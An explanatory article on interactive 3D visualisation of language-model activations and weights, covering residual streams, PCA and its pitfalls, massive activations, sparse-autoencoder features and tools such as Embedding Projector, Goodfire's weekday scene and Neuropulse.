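# Interactive 3D Visualisation of Neural Network Activations and Weights

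## What a 3D view of a neural network shows

Interactive 3D visualisation of a neural network draws the numbers inside the network as a scene that a viewer can turn, zoom and click, usually in a web browser. The scene may be a cloud of dots, a path that runs from one word of a text to the next, a few arrows, or a stack of coloured blocks. People build these scenes to explain to newcomers how a network computes, or to find out what a particular network has learned. Most of the difficulties arise in the second use.

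A neural network does arithmetic in a sequence of layers. Its weights are numbers set during training that turn one layer's results into the next layer's, and they are the same for every input. The results, called activations, are computed each time the network runs and change with the input. Each activation is a vector, or list of numbers, that the network computes at one layer for one position in the input.

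Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which all the layers share. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and whatever each layer so far has added. The stream does no processing itself; each layer reads from it through one weight matrix, computes something, and adds the result back through another.

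Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta with eight billion weights, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token, according to *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025). One token therefore produces 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers across the layers, and a ten-token question produces more than 1.3 million. The largest model in the family has 126 layers and a residual stream of 16,384 numbers per token, according to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

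A scene has room for only three coordinates, so a 3D view needs a projection, a rule that turns each long vector into two or three coordinates. The viewer cannot see any information that the projection discards. Plotting three of the 4,096 numbers directly does not work because, as Elhage and colleagues put it, the residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the whole space, along with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would change all the individual numbers but not the model's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect number 17, taken alone, to mean anything. Researchers instead look for a direction, a vector in activation space along which they think some concept, such as past tense or politeness, varies. They draw this vector as an arrow.

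### From a prompt to a picture

*Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* (Goodfire, 2026) includes an interactive scene that shows what Llama 3.1 8B computes when it answers questions such as "What day comes five days after Sunday?" Its dots form seven clusters in a rough circle, one for each day of the week.

Building a scene like this begins with the prompts. Seven starting days and seven intervals give 49 questions, each labelled with its correct answer. The model then runs on all 49 while a few extra lines of code copy out the residual stream without affecting the run.

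The next step is to choose which vectors to keep, because 32 layers and a dozen tokens per question are too many for one picture. The last token is the usual choice because a transformer predicts the next word from that position, and its attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information from one token's stream to another's) can already have brought the day and the interval there. Choosing the layer takes more trial and error. *Activation Space Viewer*, an online tool for the model Qwen3-32B, records the last token's 5,120 numbers at ten points between the bottom of the network and the top.

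Choosing one layer and one token gives one vector for each of the 49 questions, or 200,704 numbers in total. Projection reduces each vector to three coordinates, so the browser receives and draws only 147 numbers.

Two programming interfaces can draw the 3D view. The older one, WebGL, lets a web page show 3D graphics without a plug-in. MDN's *WebGL tutorial* describes a WebGL program as JavaScript for control plus shader code, which runs on the computer's graphics processor. A shader takes a dot's three coordinates and the position of an imaginary camera, and calculates where the dot belongs on the screen. When the viewer drags the mouse, the camera moves and the shader repeats the calculation for every dot, fast enough that the motion looks smooth.

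WebGPU, the newer interface, does this too, but it also lets a page use the graphics processor for general arithmetic, including running a language model. *WebGPU is now supported in major browsers* (Beaufort, 2025) announced that Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari all support it, though not yet on every operating system. W3C's *GPU for the Web Working Group* page lists it as a Candidate Recommendation Draft, which is not yet a finished web standard. Instead of loading a file of dot coordinates that someone computed beforehand, a page that computes as well as draws can download the model's weights and produce activations for a sentence the viewer has just typed. WebGPU makes this feasible for models with billions of weights.

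Dots on a flat screen give few hints of depth. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google's viewer of that name adds them by drawing nearer dots larger, fading distant ones into fog, and starting with the scene slowly rotating. Clicking a dot lists its nearest neighbours and their distances. This list can be more useful than the picture if the software measures distances between the full vectors rather than between their 3D projections. Rotating the scene only moves the camera, so it recovers nothing that the projection discarded.

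### Architecture diagrams and data spaces

Scenes that look alike can differ in what position means. In an architecture diagram, position shows where something belongs in the program. Layer 2 is next to layer 1 because it runs after it, and the cell in row 5 and column 9 of a block is the number in row 5 and column 9 of a matrix. In a data space, each dot is usually one activation, positioned by projecting its vector, so two dots are close together when their vectors are similar in the respects the projection preserves. *iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) makes much the same distinction between pictures of a network's architecture and pictures of what it has learned in its review of earlier tools. Reading one kind as if it were the other leads to errors, because neighbouring cells in an architecture diagram need not be similar.

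*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) traces plots of activations to Jeffrey Elman, who around 1990 trained small networks on artificial sentences and projected their activations onto dimensions that turned out to track grammatical number or the kind of verb. In December 2016, Google released a web page where anyone could upload a table of vectors and move around in it. *Open sourcing the Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, 2016) announced this standalone site and a version inside TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. An embedding is a vector that stands for an item of data, such as a word or an image. The tool is a pure example of a data space, and it handles activations as well as it handles embeddings.

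InfoQ's *TensorSpace.js Delivers Neural Network 3D Visualization Framework* (2018) introduced programmers to TensorSpace.js, which shows a neural network as an architecture diagram. Zhu, one of its developers, recalled that the group built it because they could find no interactive 3D model of a neural network. The example in TensorSpace's documentation gives a picture of a 5 to LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits. The network filters and shrinks the 28-by-28-pixel picture twice, passes the result through layers of 120 and 84 numbers, and outputs ten numbers, one for each digit. The page draws all these stages in order and fills them with the values from the run.

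In December 2023 the programmer Brendan Bycroft did something similar for language models with *LLM Visualization*, where every cell of every block is a single number. It shows a working network, which Bycroft describes in *Brendan Bycroft's Home Page & Projects* as a tiny GPT that only sorts a short list of the letters A, B and C. Hackaday's *An Animated Walkthrough Of How Large Language Models Work* (2024) reports that the network has around 85,000 weights and the list has six letters. *LLM Visualization* can also draw GPT-2, OpenAI's much larger model from 2019, but it shows only the structure because the weights would add hundreds of megabytes to the download.

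Both kinds of scene are in use in 2026. LLM-Visualized, which AInauten News' *Show HN* (2026) reported in March, draws the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and fills it with real activations. luma.gl's *Inside a Transformer* takes the viewer through ten stages of a language model without running one, so its pictures are only illustrations. Among data spaces, *Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals* shows layer 12 of Llama 3.1 70B on three axes that follow the bends of the cloud. Goodfire's weekday scene adds a fitted curve through the seven clusters. A curve or surface that activations lie on or near is called a manifold. The viewer can move a slider to push an activation along this curve and see how the model's answer shifts. Changing an activation during a run is called an intervention.

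Several of the tools draw very large collections as flat maps. *WizMap* (2023) names two, Deepscatter and regl-scatterplot, which handle 2D embeddings of up to billions of points. *Embedding Atlas* (2025), an open-source viewer from Apple, draws millions of points in real time and lets the user filter them by metadata. Its demonstration shows 196,630 wine reviews.

Neuropulse's *A real transformer, laid bare* mixes the two kinds of scene. The site runs Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, in the viewer's browser and draws the residual stream as 3,072 dots. Each dot is one number in the vector, whereas a dot in a data space is a whole activation. The dots' positions come from a projection of the first layer's attention weights, so numbers that attention reads in similar ways sit near each other. These positions do not depend on the prompt. A dot's brightness shows the number's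 current value. The developers say that every pixel is a function of the model's real data, and they supply a test that compares the site's arithmetic with a reference copy. Even an accurate picture does not explain what a bright dot means, though. If Elhage and colleagues are right that the residual stream has no privileged basis, a suitably rotated copy of Phi-3-mini would write the same sentences with a very different pattern of bright dots.

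### Principal component analysis

The standard linear projection is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular axes along which the data vary most. Suppose there are n activations, each a vector x of p numbers (p = 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). The procedure has three steps.

1. Centre the data. Compute the average vector m and subtract it from every x, so that the cloud sits around zero.
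2. Find the axes. Put the centred vectors into a table X with n rows, and compute the covariance matrix C = XᵀX / n, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. Then solve C u = λ u. Each solution pairs an axis u, of length 1, with a number λ, the variance of the data along that axis. Rank the axes by λ.
3. Project. A vector's coordinate on an axis is u · (x − m): multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. The three top axes give the three coordinates.

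No other three axes would give a reconstruction of the original vectors with a lower squared error. *Application of kernel principal component analysis for optical vector atomic magnetometry*, which applies the method to a magnetic sensor, notes that maximising variance is equivalent to minimising this error.

Explained variance measures how much of the spread in the data the best three axes keep. It is the sum of the λs of the chosen axes divided by the sum of all the λs. If the top three are 6, 3 and 1 and the rest add up to 10, the picture keeps half of the spread. *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes*, on the genes of microbial communities, reports that it is not unusual for two axes to capture over 95 per cent. The share may be lower for activations, and without the figure a viewer cannot tell whether a picture is nearly complete or leaves out most of the spread.

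PCA picks the directions in which activations vary most, and these may not be relevant to what the viewer wants to study. The dots in the *Activation Space Viewer* come from 350 pairs of answers to decision problems. In each pair, one answer follows evidential decision theory and the other follows causal decision theory, two rival accounts of rational choice. According to the tool's notes, the PCA axes often reflect the category of the scenario or the format of the question, so someone looking for a difference between the two theories may instead be seeing differences between question formats.

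PCA also determines each axis only up to its sign. If u solves the equation then so does −u, with the same λ, and the variance gives no reason to prefer either. Three axes allow eight combinations of signs. Four of these are the same picture turned round, which the viewer could reach by dragging the mouse, and the other four are its mirror image. A picture and its mirror image are therefore equally valid, and it means nothing that the weekdays run clockwise or that a spiral winds to the right. (When two axes carry exactly the same variance, as they do for evenly spaced dots on a perfect circle, even their angle within the plane is arbitrary.)

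Bro, Acar and Kolda (2008), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, remark that people seldom mention this ambiguity, although it can significantly affect their conclusions, and offer a method for choosing the sign. The ambiguity causes problems when someone compares or averages several PCAs. For *Acoustic-Emergent Phonology in the Amplitude Envelope of Child-Directed Speech*, the researchers averaged axes over several samples of speech and had to remove the plus and minus signs first, since opposite versions of one pattern would have cancelled. Similarly, if an animation steps through the layers of a model and the software runs PCA afresh at each one, a cloud of points may seem to turn inside out between two layers when only a sign has flipped.

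A 3D projection can show distant vectors as a single dot. The vectors (1, 2, 3, 0) and (1, 2, 3, 50) are 50 units apart, but dropping the fourth number turns both into (1, 2, 3), and rotating the view can't separate them. PCA on these two vectors alone would keep them apart, because all their variance lies along the fourth coordinate. But suppose the dataset also contains many thousands of vectors that range over hundreds of units in each of the first three coordinates and have 0 in the fourth. The top three PCA axes are then very nearly the first three coordinates, and the two dots almost coincide even though the explained variance is close to 100 per cent.

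By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance between two vectors equals their squared distance in a 3D PCA view plus their squared distance along all the axes left out. So, as long as the software has not stretched the axes, two vectors are at least as far apart as their dots appear. Dots that touch may or may not represent vectors that are close, because with 4,096 numbers per vector, there are 4,093 unseen directions in which they could differ.

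### Other ways to choose coordinates

Two common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, do not use straight axes. t-SNE places the dots so that near neighbours stay near, and UMAP does much the same using a graph that links neighbouring points. In both, the larger distances in the picture are unreliable. Smilkov recommended PCA for the internal structure of a set of vectors and t-SNE for local neighbourhoods and clusters.

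A user can also keep straight axes but choose them for their meaning instead of their spread. In the Embedding Projector, the user types two search terms. The software averages the vectors whose labels match each term and uses the difference between the two averages as an axis. If the labels are classes, such as the seven possible answers to a weekday question, each average is a class mean. In Smilkov's example, from a collection of 35,000 email phrases, the hundred nearest neighbours of "See attachments." spread out from casual to formal along an axis that runs from "yeah" to "yes".

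A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read some property, such as the tense of a verb, from the activations of a network whose weights stay frozen. If the probe is linear, its own weights form a direction that one can draw. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but Belinkov and Glass point out that the network may not use it. They cite a study of machine translation in which a probe recovered the tense from sentence vectors about 90 per cent of the time, while the translations had the right tense only 79 per cent of the time.

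A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is a feature. A 3D view can draw it as an arrow through the cloud of dots, but the arrow is projected in the same way as the dots and may lose most of its length.

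## How activation clouds and paths are made, and what each choice adds

A browser tool that appeared in 2026 draws a 3D curve for any concept a user names, such as the days of the week, using activations from Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of the model in Goodfire's weekday scene. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes the prompts and labels each with its correct answer, such as Friday for "What day comes 3 days after Tuesday?" Llama-3-8B reads each prompt, and the tool records the last token's activation at a chosen layer. PCA reduces each activation vector from 4,096 numbers to 64. The tool then averages the vectors that share a label, fits a smooth curve through the averages, takes 300 points along the curve and projects them to three dimensions with a second PCA.

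Only the activations come from Llama. The developer chooses the prompts and the token, does the averaging and adds the curve. Most of this method comes from *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), a paper about steering models along such curves.

Shortening the vectors to 64 numbers matters least. The developer calls the figure somewhat arbitrary and expects 32 or 128 to work as well. The step can lose information only when there are more than 65 prompts, because a set of points always spans fewer dimensions than it has points. Two points span at most a line, and three at most a plane. Wurgaft and colleagues ask 49 weekday questions, which span at most 48 dimensions, so reducing them to 64 discards nothing.

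Averaging changes the picture far more, because it hides how widely the activations in each class scatter. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured this scatter in Llama 3.1 8B. They took 32,799 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day, and projected the last token's activations onto the plane of the weekday circle. The seven class means formed a ring, with neighbouring days about 0.90 of the ring's radius apart. Individual activations typically lay 0.65 of a radius from their class mean, so the clouds for neighbouring days overlapped. Most of this scatter arose because the preceding text shifts all seven days together. When the researchers made seven versions of each excerpt, one for each day, and subtracted the average activation of the seven, the scatter fell to 0.23 of a radius and seven separate clusters appeared.

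Averaging also makes a 3D view look more complete, because it leaves fewer points. Seven points span at most six dimensions, so the best three axes keep at least half of their spread, whatever the model. Four points, such as the means for the seasons, fit into three dimensions with no loss.

At most seven of the 300 points on the weekday curve are averages of real activations, and the curve-fitting formula generates the rest. Gupta and colleagues looked for inputs whose activations would fall on the curve between days. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Sentences that left the day uncertain ("Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday") mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the ring and kept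 it in line with one of the two days. None of these inputs filled the gaps, so for weekdays in this model the evidence supports seven clusters in a ring, and the curve fitting adds the smooth line between them. Concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, may behave differently, and Gupta and colleagues leave them for future work.

### When a loop is evidence

A program that closes a curve through a set of points always draws a loop, whether the points stand for weekdays or for items with no natural order, so only the order of the labels around the loop can count as evidence.

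Seven labels can be arranged around a circle in 7! = 5,040 ways. Each order can be rotated to seven positions and read in either direction, so there are 5,040 / 14 = 360 different orders, only one of which matches the calendar. In general, n labels have (n − 1)!/2 orders. If the labels were placed at random, the correct order would appear 1 time in 360 for the days of the week and 1 time in nearly 20 million for the months. For the four seasons it would appear 1 time in 3, so a correct loop of seasons is very weak evidence that the order isn't due to chance. With three labels, the correct order would appear every time.

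These odds are for a single look. Someone who steps through all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B gets 32 looks. If the layers were independent, the chance of seeing a correct week at least once would rise to about 1 in 12, but neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true figure is lower. For the seasons, five independent looks would give an 87 per cent chance.

The order in which the software joins the points also affects what a path shows. For weekdays and months, Wurgaft and colleagues sort the class means by their angle in the plane of the first two PCA axes. This produces a single loop around the centre whatever the labels are, so a scrambled week would look as tidy as a correct one until someone read the labels. For letters and ages, they join the means in the known order, so a model whose activations don't follow that order would produce a tangled path.

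Gupta and colleagues also join the days in calendar order, but they add a check that does not depend on the drawing. They measure the distances between the seven means in the full activation space and find the shortest of the 360 possible closed tours through them. This tour followed calendar order for every curve they fitted, including a separate curve at each layer from 2 to 28.

The odds hold only if nothing in the prompts favours the correct order. The Llama-3-8B tool's developer acknowledges that asking questions such as "What day comes two days before Wednesday?" for every weekday may create a cycle that would not otherwise exist.

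A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a model cannot do the arithmetic, and that its last activation carries only a trace of the day named in the question. Let the seven traces be perpendicular vectors of length 1, so that all the days are equally far apart. Suppose also that every question asks for the day that comes either one or two days later. Questions with the answer Wednesday then name Monday or Tuesday, and questions with the answer Thursday name Tuesday or Wednesday. The class means for Wednesday and Thursday both contain the trace of Tuesday, which puts them about 0.71 apart. The means of days that are not neighbours share no trace and are 1 apart. The choice of questions alone therefore makes PCA arrange the seven means in a perfect circle, in calendar order, with 65 per cent of the spread on its first two axes.

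Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this problem because they combine all seven starting days with all seven intervals. The questions for each answer then name every day once, so the traces cancel when the software compares the averages. Prompts that a language model writes on request may not be balanced this way.

Another safeguard is to use prompts without arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days into 20 ordinary sentences, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and recorded the activation at the day's token. The mean activations for the days still followed calendar order. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) treats the days as a circle at layer 19 of the same model, using 420 prompts that give a time and a day. The weekday ring in Llama 3.1 8B therefore does not depend on one style of prompt. A user who types a new concept into the browser tool has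 no such checks, and PCA can also bend ordered data into curves for purely mathematical reasons.

The choice of token and layer determines whether the picture contains any information about days. With the arithmetic questions, Gupta and colleagues could identify the day perfectly from its own token at layer 2 and every later layer. From the last token at layer 2, they recovered the day only 12.2 per cent of the time, below the 14.3 per cent (1 in 7) expected from guessing. A tool that reads the last token would still draw a closed curve at that layer. Accuracy at the last token did not pass 80 per cent until layer 18.

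Automatic zooming can hide this kind of failure. In web text, the weekday ring shrinks to roughly a tenth of its original radius at tokens after the day's name, and the day becomes almost impossible to identify. Gupta and colleagues draw these rings twice, first on a common scale, where they collapse towards the centre, and then with each one enlarged. A viewer that fits every scene to the window shows only the enlarged version.

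The leading PCA axes may also reflect some other property of the prompts. When Gupta and colleagues varied the clock time along with the day, the first axis followed the hour and explained 19.5 per cent of the variance. The weekday ring lay in the second and third axes, which explained 13.5 and 11.5 per cent. A third axis is useful here because a flat plot of the first two would have shown the ring edge-on, and sorting the days by their angle in that plane could have given the wrong order.

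### Paths across tokens and layers

A path joins activations in sequence, either from token to token at one layer or from layer to layer at one token. Singh and Mueller's *Semantic Pathway*, a tool presented at the IEEE VIS conference in 2025, traces words through the layers of GPT-2. It records each token's 768-number vector at every layer, the attention weights between tokens and the probabilities of the next word, then draws each word's vectors as a chain of dots.

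Singh and Mueller place the chain's dots in two dimensions with t-SNE, which kept local structure better than PCA, the method they tried first. They acknowledge that t-SNE may distort the space and advise users to interpret distances and trajectories qualitatively. They show only the layers where the vector changes most, so a path seems to change more from step to step than the full sequence would. They also average the attention weights over GPT-2's 12 attention heads, which can hide what individual heads do.

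One of Singh and Mueller's observations is probably an artefact of the visualisation. The tool's Compare Mode draws an earlier word's path twice, once for each of two words that the model generates later. In their example, the two paths for "of" separate, which they attribute to GPT-2 recomputing the word's vectors as the text grows. But a token's vectors in GPT-2 depend only on that token and the ones before it, so recomputing them for a longer text gives the same numbers, apart from rounding. Unless the two texts differ before "of", the separation must have another cause, most likely t-SNE, which computes a new layout for each set of points. Singh and Mueller also report that paths separate even where the attention patterns are nearly identical, which fits this explanation.

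With PCA, a designer can use one set of axes for all layers or compute a new set for each. With shared axes, the step from one dot to the next is exactly the projection of what the layer in between added to the residual stream. If the axes change between layers, the step combines the layer's contribution with the movement of the axes, and a viewer cannot separate the two by eye.

Fitting separate axes to each layer gives the best view of that layer on its own. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) fits PCA separately at layers 0, 12, 18 and 33 of a Gemma 3 model. Its author uses the plots only as illustrations, not to measure clustering. At layer 12, the author also checks whether the first axis merely follows vector length, and repeats the PCA with every vector scaled to length 1.

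Differences in vector length are a particular problem when layers share PCA axes. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) found that vectors in GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B grow longer with depth, with a sharp rise in the last block. Variance depends on the square of length, so vectors ten times as long can contribute a hundred times as much to the PCA. The late layers then determine the axes, and the early layers appear as a small clump.

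Ning and colleagues therefore scale every vector to length 1 before fitting one PCA to all the layers, and the layers then appear in an orderly progression. They also average the vectors, either over many texts or over all positions in a text, because a plot of every vector would be unreadable. When they average over texts, each layer of GPT-2 appears as a wavy line, which comes from the vectors GPT-2 adds to mark each token's position. They can reuse the fitted axes and plot limits in another run so that the two pictures share the same coordinates.

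Scaling every vector to length 1 shows how a vector's direction changes along the path, but the steps are no longer the layers' contributions. For example, if a vector starts as (10, 0) and a layer adds (0, 30), the result is (10, 30), with the first component unchanged. After scaling, the vector goes from (1, 0) to about (0.32, 0.95), as if the layer had removed two-thirds of the first component.

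The designer also adds the lines between the dots. A model has no activation between the tokens "capital" and "of". Between the outputs of two successive blocks, it has only one other state, because a block first adds the result of attention and then the result of its MLP, the part that processes each token separately. Ning and colleagues record the stream after both additions. The stream jumps from one state to the next, but a straight line suggests steady movement, and a smooth curve adds bends and may extend past the dots.

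A measurement in the full space can support an animation without relying on any of these choices. *Selected Mechanistic Interpretability Tools Showcase*, from Stanford's Precision Neurotherapeutics Lab, includes a viewer that shows the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B in 2D and 3D PCA, token by token, through 26 layers, for texts that describe symptoms of depression. The lab also used the unprojected vectors to compute the energy distance, a measure of how different two sets of vectors are. At certain layers, distances within a category of symptoms were 50 per cent smaller than distances between categories, and the clustering was most prominent in layers 19 to 24.

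### A few very large coordinates

Even at a single layer, a few coordinates with very large variance can dominate a PCA. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 10,000 and each of the other 4,095 has a variance of 1. The large coordinate holds 10,000 / 14,095, or 71 per cent, of the total variance and becomes the first axis. Every other axis holds about 0.007 per cent. The 3D plot explains a respectable 71 per cent of the variance, but its points form a thin line, and it leaves out nearly everything that distinguishes one text from another.

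Real models contain coordinates like this. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found values that can be 100,000 times larger than others, which they called massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, these occur in two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values stay much the same whatever the input.

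One such token per text is enough to produce the example above. If one token in a hundred has the value 1,000 in some coordinate and the others have 0, the variance of that coordinate is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900. A viewer that plots every token of a text will have this problem, but a cloud made only from last tokens, such as the weekday scene, may avoid it. A large value shared by every dot in a cloud adds nothing to the variance.

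Maximum activations differ widely among newer models. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same 5,000 texts through 27 versions of open models. The largest value was in the hundreds for the Qwen3.5 models and about 700,000 for Gemma 3 27B, and model size alone did not predict it. In their main set of 24 models, 20 met the usual test for massive activations, which is a value above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median for the same token.

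Chen and colleagues also saw that the largest values rise sharply in the early or middle layers of Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss and then stay high, but build up more gradually in Qwen3.5 and Gemma. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the massive activations in the models it examines to one layer, after which the residual stream carries them with nearly the same properties for every input. In a path across layers, a token with such an activation would make one very large jump and then stay far from all the other tokens.

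Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the effect on PCA in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In the middle layers of ten models, the first axis held between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced that share from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Leaving it out barely helped with Qwen2.5 7B, where the first axis still held 99.7 per cent.

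Other measurements are less extreme. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the largest coordinate holds about 9 per cent of the variance on average, and between 1 and 17 per cent depending on the model. It measures single coordinates, whereas a PCA axis can combine several, and it uses a different sample of tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum values of only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, compared with about 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. The low Llama figure is compatible with Delisle and Tan's result if the sample left out first tokens, where Llama's large values are concentrated. In the models with large values in the middle layers, one or two PCA axes were enough to capture 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in those layers, while the models without such values needed hundreds.

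A high explained variance can therefore be a warning sign. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen2.5 7B that explained 99.96 per cent of the variance in its activations but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the first axis. A 3D plot of the same activations could capture more than 99 per cent of the variance and show almost nothing about the content of the text.

Designers have several remedies. Ning and colleagues often leave out the first token, and when they keep it they scale all vectors to length 1. Delisle and Tan remove the first axis from the activations before they train their autoencoders, and a visualisation tool could do the same before drawing. *Latent Performance Profiling* caps extreme values in the five coordinates with the highest variance. Each remedy produces a different picture from the same activations, so designers need to state which one they used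 when they publish a scene.

### Live graphs of features

Some 3D scenes do not take their positions from activation space. *AXON*, by the developer 09Catho, draws sparse autoencoder features as a glowing network that grows while GPT-2 writes. For each new token, the program runs the layer 8 residual stream through a sparse autoencoder. It keeps the most active features, with a slider setting the number between 5 and 30, and drops any below a threshold. Each remaining feature becomes a dot labelled from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features. A line joins every pair of features active on the same token.

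The activation values come from the model and the autoencoder. The positions come from a force-directed layout, an algorithm that treats each line as a spring and makes the dots repel one another until the forces roughly balance. Features that often occur together end up close to each other. The layout does not use the features' directions in activation space, so two features with almost the same direction can sit far apart if they are never active on the same token, and two perpendicular features can sit side by side.

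The rule for drawing lines also creates clusters. With 15 features per token, each token adds at most 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 lines, which connect all its features to each other and pull them into a clump. A feature that is active on nearly every token is linked to all the clumps and tends to settle among them, even if it reveals little about the text. Fifteen features picked at random for each token would also form a clump, so running the same layout on random features would be a useful control. Any structure that still appears comes from the drawing rule.

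Brightness is closer to the data, because it represents the strength of a feature's activation. But the program also fades the dots with a timed animation, so a dim dot may be left over from an earlier token. 09Catho describes the graph as "a literal map" of what the model is thinking, but none of the program's six automated checks tests whether the distances in the graph mean anything. They confirm, for instance, that the same prompt gives the same top features in three runs, and that a prompt about France activates features related to geography.

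The features can also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random start, and ranked the features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. Of the 50 most important features in one autoencoder, 47 had no close match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. These autoencoders limited the number of active features but not the size of their activations. When they added a penalty on size, the share of top features that recurred rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent.

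## Drawing weights as directions

Weights can appear in the same scene as activations because many of them come in lists as long as an activation vector. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, each MLP neuron has 4,096 incoming and 4,096 outgoing weights. Software can draw either list as an arrow from the origin.

In a toy residual stream of two numbers, a neuron might have incoming weights (3, 4), outgoing weights (2, −6) and a bias (a constant the neuron adds) of −2. If the activation is (1, 1), the neuron computes 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. It then applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the result is still 5, and the neuron adds 5 × (2, −6) = (10, −30) to the stream. The incoming weights, drawn as an arrow, show the direction the neuron reads, because among activations of the same length, the one pointing along this arrow gives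 the largest result. The arrow for the outgoing weights shows the direction the neuron writes. In the layer's matrices, the incoming weights form a row of the first matrix and the outgoing weights a column of the second.

Llama, Gemma and many other recent models use gated neurons, which have two reading arrows. Such a neuron takes two readings of the same activation, passes one of them (the gate) through a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiplies the two together (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*). Phi-3-mini, the model that Neuropulse runs, has 8,192 gated neurons in each of its 32 layers, according to the documentation of Zero TVM, another browser program that can run it. With two reading arrows and one writing arrow per neuron, the model has 786,432 arrows, so a readable scene can show only a small selection.

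Tokens can be drawn as arrows too, because a language model's last matrix, the unembedding, has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation with that token's column. Multiplying a neuron's outgoing arrow by the same matrix gives a list of the tokens that the neuron promotes or suppresses, which can serve as a label. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses such lists and, for Llama 3.1 8B, concentrates on middle-to-late layers, where the residual stream aligns best with the unembedding. Labels for neurons in earlier layers of that model are likely to be less reliable.

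A sparse autoencoder feature can also be drawn as an arrow, using its decoder direction, the vector that the autoencoder adds to its output when the feature is active. For example, researchers have drawn these arrows along the curve that represents character counts in a language model. The arrows show the autoencoder's weights, not the language model's.

*GPT-2's Attention Weights, Visualized* (Parhar, 2025) shows GPT-2's attention heads stacked in a 3D scene. Despite their name, attention weights are activations in the sense used here, because the model computes them for each prompt.

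An arrow showing a neuron's incoming weights may need correcting before it is drawn in the same scene as activations. A model normalises the residual stream before a layer reads it, and usually multiplies each number by a trained gain. If the gains are 0.1 and 2, a neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) responds to the direction (0.1, 2), which is 42 degrees from (1, 1). *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) therefore distinguishes the raw row of weights from an effective reader, which includes the normalisation and the slope of the activation function, averaged over a set of inputs.

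### Position and brightness in Neuropulse

Neuropulse positions its dots by running PCA on the columns of the weight matrix that feeds the attention heads of the first layer. The matrix has 9,216 rows and 3,072 columns. Each row is a reading arrow, and each column holds the 9,216 weights that multiply one number of the residual stream. Each dot therefore represents one of those numbers, not the tip of a reading arrow, and numbers that attention uses in similar ways appear close together.

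The visualisation then uses the same layout for all 32 layers, although each layer has its own attention matrix and may group the numbers differently. Someone chose the matrix, the layer and the projection method, so the developers' statement that the model itself shapes the geometry, "not by hand", is true only of the calculation. A layout calculated from layer 20 would come from the model just as much.

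A dot's position can change without any change in what the model does. If someone doubles the first layer's gain for number 17 and halves every weight in column 17, the two changes cancel in every product and the model's output stays the same. Dot 17 still moves, because Neuropulse projects the raw columns.

Brightness has a firmer basis, since it shows a number that the model has just computed, and Neuropulse ships six tests of the computation. A viewer can run them by clicking a wrench icon, and the results appear in the browser's console. They compare Neuropulse with stored results from a more precise copy of Phi-3-mini:

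- The first test checks that both programs split each prompt into the same tokens.
- The second compares all 3,072 residual-stream numbers at nine of the 32 layers.
- The third recomputes the last layer's attention by a second method.
- The fourth compares the probabilities of the next token for 15 prompts, at five steps each.
- The fifth checks the top choice over ten steps after a 290-token prompt.
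- The sixth draws 5,000 tokens and checks that their frequencies match the model's probabilities.

The developers expect the residual stream to differ slightly from the reference copy's, because Neuropulse stores each weight in four bits, but they expect the top token to match throughout the test set. Passing would be good evidence that the numbers that determine the brightness are right. An error in one of the 23 layers that the second test skips would probably still show up, because each layer builds on the ones before it.
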